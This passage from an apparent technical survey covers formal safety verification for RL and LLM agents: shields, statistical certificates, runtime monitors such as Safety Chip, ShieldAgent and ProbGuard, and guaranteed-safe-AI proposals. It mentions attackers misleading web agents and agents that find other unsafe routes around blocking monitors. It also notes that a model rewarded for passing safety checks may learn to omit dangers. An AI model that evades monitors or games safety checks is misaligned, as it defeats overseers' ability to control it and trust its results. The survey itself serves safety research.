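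Another test of RepairRL used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. In the changed game, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. A fixed shield based on the original rate failed in every test run. RepairRL never let the submarine run out and earned an average reward of 59, compared with 20 and 22 for the two penalty methods, which were also safe. To achieve this, it dropped some of the goals for rescuing divers.

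In the repair log from this game, the specification already contained a symbol for a faster rate of oxygen loss, along with the assumption that it would be false, so the program only had to remove that assumption. A specification written by engineers who had never thought of a faster rate would have been harder to repair.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new assumptions permit the observed events and that some controller can satisfy the new rules. This restores the claim about the policy, but for a different formula, and makes the assumptions agree with one new example. It doesn't show that the new model matches the world, since another assumption may fail later, and each repair begins only after a violation.

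It also does not show that the learned notion of safety matches what people mean by safe. A repair can only leave a rule unchanged or weaken it, so a series of surprises could gradually remove requirements that people care about. A safety officer can read the log and review each change. It would be wise to stop a dangerous machine until she has reviewed the change.

### Certificates from sampled runs

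When no usable model exists, an engineer can run the policy many times and count violations. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses such runs to find both where and how often a policy is safe.

The program learns two nested regions of states. At a chosen level of confidence, the violation rate is at most, say, 1% in the smaller region and 5% in the larger one. States that lie only in the larger region are called "tentatively unsafe". A neural network generates more of these states, and the agent trains on them to become safer there and bring the two limits closer together.

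The certificate applies to one policy at one stage of training. After the agent trains on the new states, it has a different policy, so the engineer needs a new certificate based on new runs.

Prashant and Easwaran assume that runs sampled during training represent the runs the same policy will produce in use. They call this assumption trivial, but if training takes place in a simulator, it includes the assumption that the simulator matches the real world. The certificate then gives a statistical estimate only of whether the policy satisfies the requirement in the simulator. If the runs come from the real warehouse under normal conditions, the certificate estimates whether the policy satisfies the requirement there under those conditions. In both cases, a person has to supply the rule that marks a run as safe or unsafe.

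A related method comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning results on sampled cases into guarantees about new ones. It can test a safety filter, a component that changes an agent's action when it predicts an accident. The engineer starts N simulated runs from randomly chosen states that the filter classifies as safe, and counts the k runs that end in an accident. The accident rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, if

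Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With no accidents the sum is just (1 − ε)^N, which leads back to the 3/n rule.

If there are too many accidents, the usual response is to shrink the region that the filter classifies as safe until it passes a new test. This can restrict a robot everywhere because of problems in a few places. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies such problems when they arise because the robot misjudges people.

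In his example, a self-driving car meets a person crossing the road. A pedestrian moves at up to 2 metres per second in the main direction, while someone on a Segway, a motorised two-wheeler, can reach 8. The car assigns a probability to each possibility and ignores any below 0.2. It can then drive less cautiously, because it no longer has to allow for every movement a Segway rider could make.

Even if the car's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, about one in five of the people it gives a 0.19 probability of being on a Segway will be on one. The car ignores this possibility until new observations raise the probability.

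Hu also trained a simulated opponent to cause accidents. It learned to move in ways that kept the car's probabilities close to equal, so the car couldn't tell in time what kind of person it was facing. Random test runs with ordinary pedestrians would rarely include such behaviour, so a guarantee based on those runs wouldn't cover people who deliberately test the car.

Hu's method tests the filter, and later uses it, mainly in situations where the car's judgement is likely to be reliable. In a simulation with 18 variables, it certified a less restrictive filter than the standard method did. The result is a statistical estimate that the policy avoids accidents in the simulator. This also covers part of the claim about symbols, because an accident caused by mistaking a simulated Segway rider for a pedestrian counts as a failure. It doesn't show whether real people move like the simulated ones.

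### Judging what the agent actually does

All these methods take a definition of failure as given, such as a set of unsafe states or a point the train must not pass. If a program learned that definition from examples, none of these methods shows that the definition matches what people mean by safe in new cases.

Experts can test this by judging what the finished agent does. The engineer freezes the policy, lets the robot work under normal conditions with a person ready to stop it, and records 300 randomly chosen runs. The experts review these runs without seeing how the formula classified them. Any run in which someone had to step in counts as dangerous. If none of the 300 runs is dangerous, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the robot's runs under these conditions are dangerous in the experts' judgement.

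This result doesn't depend on the model, the symbols or the formula being right. It also reflects the agent's optimisation, because the runs come from the optimised policy. But it holds only while the policy and the conditions stay the same, and the experts may overlook a hazard such as a slow gas leak.

Direct testing is also too slow for rare accidents. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, so the engineer still needs a model and a formula for such risks. She can use the 300 runs to look for mistakes in both. If the experts object to a run that the formula accepts, that run is a new example of the kind of situation the original examples missed.

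## Can the approach work for general-purpose AI agents?

A language model becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools. Suppose a warehouse manager gives an agent access to the company's email, stock database and bank account, and asks it to sort out the late orders. The agent writes its actions as text, so it can compose almost any email, database command or small program rather than choosing from a short list of moves.

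General-purpose agents also lack an agreed list of states. The agent's next action depends on everything it has read so far, so two moments with identical stock records can lead to different actions. If the state includes the whole conversation, no state occurs twice, so a program can't estimate transition probabilities by counting. If the state includes only a few yes-or-no facts, someone has to choose them, and the agent's behaviour may depend on facts that person left out. The policy also changes whenever the supplier updates the model or someone edits its instructions.

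### "Stay within the authorised task"

The most natural safety notion for such an agent is that it should do only what it has permission to do. As a formula, for every action x:

G(do(x) → authorised(x))

This is a safety property in the technical sense. A monitor can check it before each action without using any probabilities, but defining "authorised" is the hard part.

If an action is authorised whenever its tool is on a list, the agent may email the customer database to a stranger, because email is on the list. A better definition for payments refers to the past:

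G(pay(x) → (¬withdrawn(x) S approved(x)))

The operator S means "since". The formula allows payment x only if the manager has approved it and has not withdrawn her approval since then.

This works well if the manager approves each payment by pressing a button, but less well if a program has to find her approval in messages written in ordinary language. "Pay the usual suppliers" may or may not cover a new kind of invoice from an old supplier, and an attacker can send an email that looks like an approval. If a program interprets such messages correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 61% chance of getting 50 payments right in a row.

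A rule that forbids a named action also misses other ways of getting the same result. An agent that is forbidden to delete a file can still overwrite it with an empty one. A rule about the outcome, such as "the records still exist", covers both cases, but the monitor then has to predict what each command will do.

A system called TemporalGuard uses past-time rules like the one above. According to *SoK* (2026), it treats a conversation as a trace, turns the messages into basic facts and checks the rules on them. This kind of logic can't add up numbers, so it can't easily express a limit on the total paid in a week. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a richer language, metric first-order temporal logic, to records of tool calls.

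### Blocking a robot's next action

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for household robots controlled by a language model. An expert writes each constraint in English, GPT-4 translates it into LTL, and the expert checks the formula. A program then combines the formulas into a single conjunction and converts it into an automaton. If the robot's next action would violate a constraint, the monitor blocks it, and a language model explains the violation so that the robot can choose again.

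In one example, a robot has to deliver a book under ten constraints. It tries to go to the bedside table, but the monitor blocks this because the robot must visit the bookshelf first. Later the robot tries to stop, and the monitor blocks that too, because a robot that has put the book on the shelf must also visit the television. The monitor can therefore enforce "eventually" rules by not letting the robot finish until it has met them.

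The researchers tested the system on simulated household tasks with one to five constraints. The "rooms" tests only restricted where the robot could go, while the "objects" tests also restricted what it could do with things:

| Agent | Safe, rooms | Successful, rooms | Safe, objects | Successful, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no constraints given | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| constraints in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
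| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The perfect safety scores follow almost directly from the set-up, because the simulator gave the monitor the truth value of each fact and a run counted as unsafe only if it entered a state that the automaton ruled out. The results for unchecked formulas are more informative, because they show that translation errors made the robot less safe and less successful.

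Such errors can be easy to miss. One example in the paper translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" as

¬grabbed(pie) U in(salmon, freezer)

A robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish obeys the sentence but violates the formula, because "until" requires the fish to end up in the freezer. Elsewhere the paper uses "weak until", which doesn't have this requirement.

In a test on a real robot, Yang, Raman and colleagues applied up to ten constraints per task. With more than five constraints, the agent that had them only in its prompt was never safe, while the Safety Chip agent always was. The researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. They also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results may exaggerate how badly current models handle constraints in a prompt.

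### Turning a policy document into weighted rules

Many companies already have written policies, which *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) turns into rules for agents that use websites. GPT-4o extracts individual policies from the documents, writes LTL rules for them, then repeatedly rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates. Experts can correct the result, but this is optional.

Each rule has a weight, which a program learns from actions labelled safe or unsafe. The probability of a possible world is proportional to e^w, where w is the total weight of the rules that the world satisfies. ShieldAgent compares the world in which the agent acts with the one in which it doesn't, and allows the action if

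P(act) − P(don't act) ≥ ε

where the user chooses ε.

Suppose the rule "delete only after confirmation" has a weight of 2, and the agent wants to delete a file without confirmation. Deleting the file violates the rule, so it scores e⁰ = 1, while not deleting it scores e² ≈ 7.4. The probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, and with ε = 0 the shield blocks the deletion. Now suppose the user asked for the deletion, and there is a second rule, "if the user asks for a deletion, carry it out", with a weight of 3. Deleting the file then scores e³ ≈ 20.1 against 7.4, so the shield allows the deletion even though nobody has confirmed it.

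Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because some may be wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly could cause many false alarms. Weighting makes sense for doubtful rules, but a rule against irreversible harm should block an action regardless of the other rules' weights.

In tests, ShieldAgent checked recordings of a web agent behaving safely and recordings of the agent violating a policy after attackers had misled it. ShieldAgent classified about 91% of the recordings correctly, compared with about 75% for GPT-4o when given the whole policy. It also flagged 4% to 6% of the safe recordings, so an agent that does 1,000 harmless tasks a day would set off about 50 false alarms. Each check took about half a minute.

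The results were weaker when ShieldAgent gave the agent feedback while it worked. The share of successful tasks that complied with the policy rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for programmers, and from 68% to 81% on a map site. Across six sites, between a fifth and a half of the successful tasks still broke the policy.

### Predicting a violation

Some dangers build up through individually harmless actions. A robot may turn on the stove, leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel and then stay away too long. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to predict such safety violations with *ProbGuard* (formerly Pro2Guard), which learns a Markov chain from recorded runs.

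An expert first chooses the yes-or-no facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has exceeded the time limit. Each combination is a state. The program then counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example, the robot is in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turns the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 0.17.

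The program adds one imaginary observation for every transition the expert hasn't ruled out, so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero. If a state has three possible successors, a transition that never occurred in 184 observations gets a probability of 1/187. With only five observations, it would get 1/8, so the program is more cautious about states with few observations.

The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The researchers tested both on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

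| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings gave the best compromise. They prevented about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour, and the agent still completed four fifths as many tasks as before. But the Markov chain describes an agent that receives no warnings, and warnings change how the agent behaves, so the chain's probabilities may be wrong after the first warning.

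The researchers also tested ProbGuard on simulated driving, with a control system that isn't a language model. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but every safe run also set off an alarm at that setting, so this warning isn't evidence that ProbGuard can tell unsafe runs from safe ones.

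Each chain came from only 30 runs, but the researchers calculate that estimating the household agent's safety to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, the estimate could be wrong if the chosen facts left out something that affects what happens next. ProbGuard learns how likely a violation is, but people still have to define which states are unsafe.

### Safe actions and finished tasks

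A monitor can block most unsafe actions and still be of little use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and recommends measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In one study it describes, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The review calls this the "verifier tax".

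The finding needs replication. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, including this one, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow areas. Of the 38 studies, they classify only ProbGuard as based on a probabilistic method.

Several newer systems constrain longer sequences of actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) is about temporal contracts, and *MENTOR* (2026) is about shielding whole procedures. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses temporal logic for static verification (checking before anything runs) and also covers liveness. Checking a whole plan before the agent starts could show that the task has no safe route.

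### How often is the translation right?

Most of these systems need a person or a program to translate English rules into logic. Language models usually write grammatical formulas, but often the wrong ones. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the new system's formulas were grammatical, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. Given five examples to imitate, general-purpose models from 2024 got the meaning right 13% to 15% of the time on the same test. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a much newer model, GPT-5.2, was wrong about 65% of the time on one group of sentences and about 50% on two others. It did worst on the group with the least nested formulas, so a short formula isn't necessarily reliable.

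Choosing the right basic facts can be harder than choosing the right operators. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the operators right in all of the warehouse sentences but got the whole formula right, including the objects and relations, in only 38.8% of them.

A wrong formula can look convincing. Under one rule in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The formulas generated for this rule often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

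Sometimes an English sentence has several meanings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences and asked for every reading. Of the 14 formulas ChatGPT returned, 11 matched a valid reading, and most of the errors concerned timing. Even a valid reading of a safety rule may not be the one the rule's author intended.

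Errors also compound across a policy's rules. If each of ten rules has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. At 50% per rule, it is about one in a thousand.

*LTLGuard* (2026) restricted a small model, Mistral-7B, to grammatical output and showed it relevant examples, which raised its translation accuracy from 7% to 40%. A person still has to check the translation of a safety rule. An expert can read the formula, which is easier than writing one. Someone who doesn't know logic can instead judge whether example traces follow the rule. A program can choose traces on which two possible translations disagree, as Roy and Huang do when learning formulas from answers.

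### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend such guarantees to AI systems far more capable than a household robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. ARIA, a British public research agency, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach.

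A model checker for the chemical warehouse has the same three parts, but the warehouse model has only six objects and one kind of action. The manager's office agent can affect anyone who reads its emails.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can model the world, or define "harm", well enough for such a proof to mean much. Whether an email harms a customer depends on what she believes, what she does next and how her bank responds. Even a rigorous proof doesn't cover these things if its model leaves them out.

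One reply is that the verifier doesn't have to rely on a single model. Bengio and colleagues work on bounding the probability of harm when the true model is unknown. The basic idea is to keep many theories of the world and give each a probability based on the data. Suppose a robot is about to move a container, and there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
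|---|---|---|
| the container is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| it has a weak seal | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| it is already leaking | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.7%, but this is far too low if the container is leaking. A cautious agent therefore uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible.

The agent can use a result from probability theory to decide which theories to keep. If the true theory starts with probability p, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. Suppose p is at least 0.1 and δ is 0.05. If the agent keeps every theory with a probability of at least 0.005, there is at least a 95% chance that it never discards the true one. Here the agent keeps the leak theory, so it has to assume a 50% risk and should leave the container alone until it has more evidence.

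This bound holds only if the true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, was among the theories from the start. If nobody included the theory that the floor is about to collapse, further calculation will not add it. Including more theories makes such an omission less likely, but also makes it more likely that some plausible theory predicts disaster for every useful action. Calculating the probabilities exactly would also be infeasible for a realistic set of theories.

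Another reply is that the model can improve as the agent works. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes world models that include a measure of their own reliability. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mainly in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should therefore mark the route as uncertified. This answers part of the objection, because the agent doesn't need a correct model of every place if it can recognise where its model is unreliable. The approach works less well for new dangers in familiar places, such as a forklift that enters the main corridor for the first time.

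Delgrange suggests that when an agent's surroundings change, a language model could write a new world model as a program for a model checker. The checker would look for inconsistencies and violations of the specification, and the language model would revise the program until it passed. Passing the check could also serve as a reward for training the language model.

Having a language model write the program could make modelling much less work, but a language model rewarded for passing safety tests may learn to leave dangers out. For example, a program with no forklifts in it easily passes a test for "no collisions with forklifts". The reward should also depend on how well the program predicts new observations. The proposal also lets the language model refine the specification, for example when a corridor is blocked. It would be safer to let it change the route but not the rule about collisions.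 The paper sets out an agenda and has no experiments.

Supporters can also answer the objection about "harm" by proving narrower properties. An engineer doesn't need to define harm to require that water and rubidium never touch, or that no payment above a certain amount goes out without the manager's approval. If the bank's software accepts such a payment only with the manager's digital signature, the proof has to cover that software but not the language model's reasoning.

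But following narrow rules doesn't make an agent safe in general. The office agent could obey both rules and still send a customer false information about a chemical. The more freedom people give an agent, the more its effects depend on how other people react, and those effects are the hardest to model. In their 2026 tutorial, Goodall and colleagues, who work on such proofs themselves, list as an open question whether any guarantee is possible when the environment's dynamics are truly unknown.
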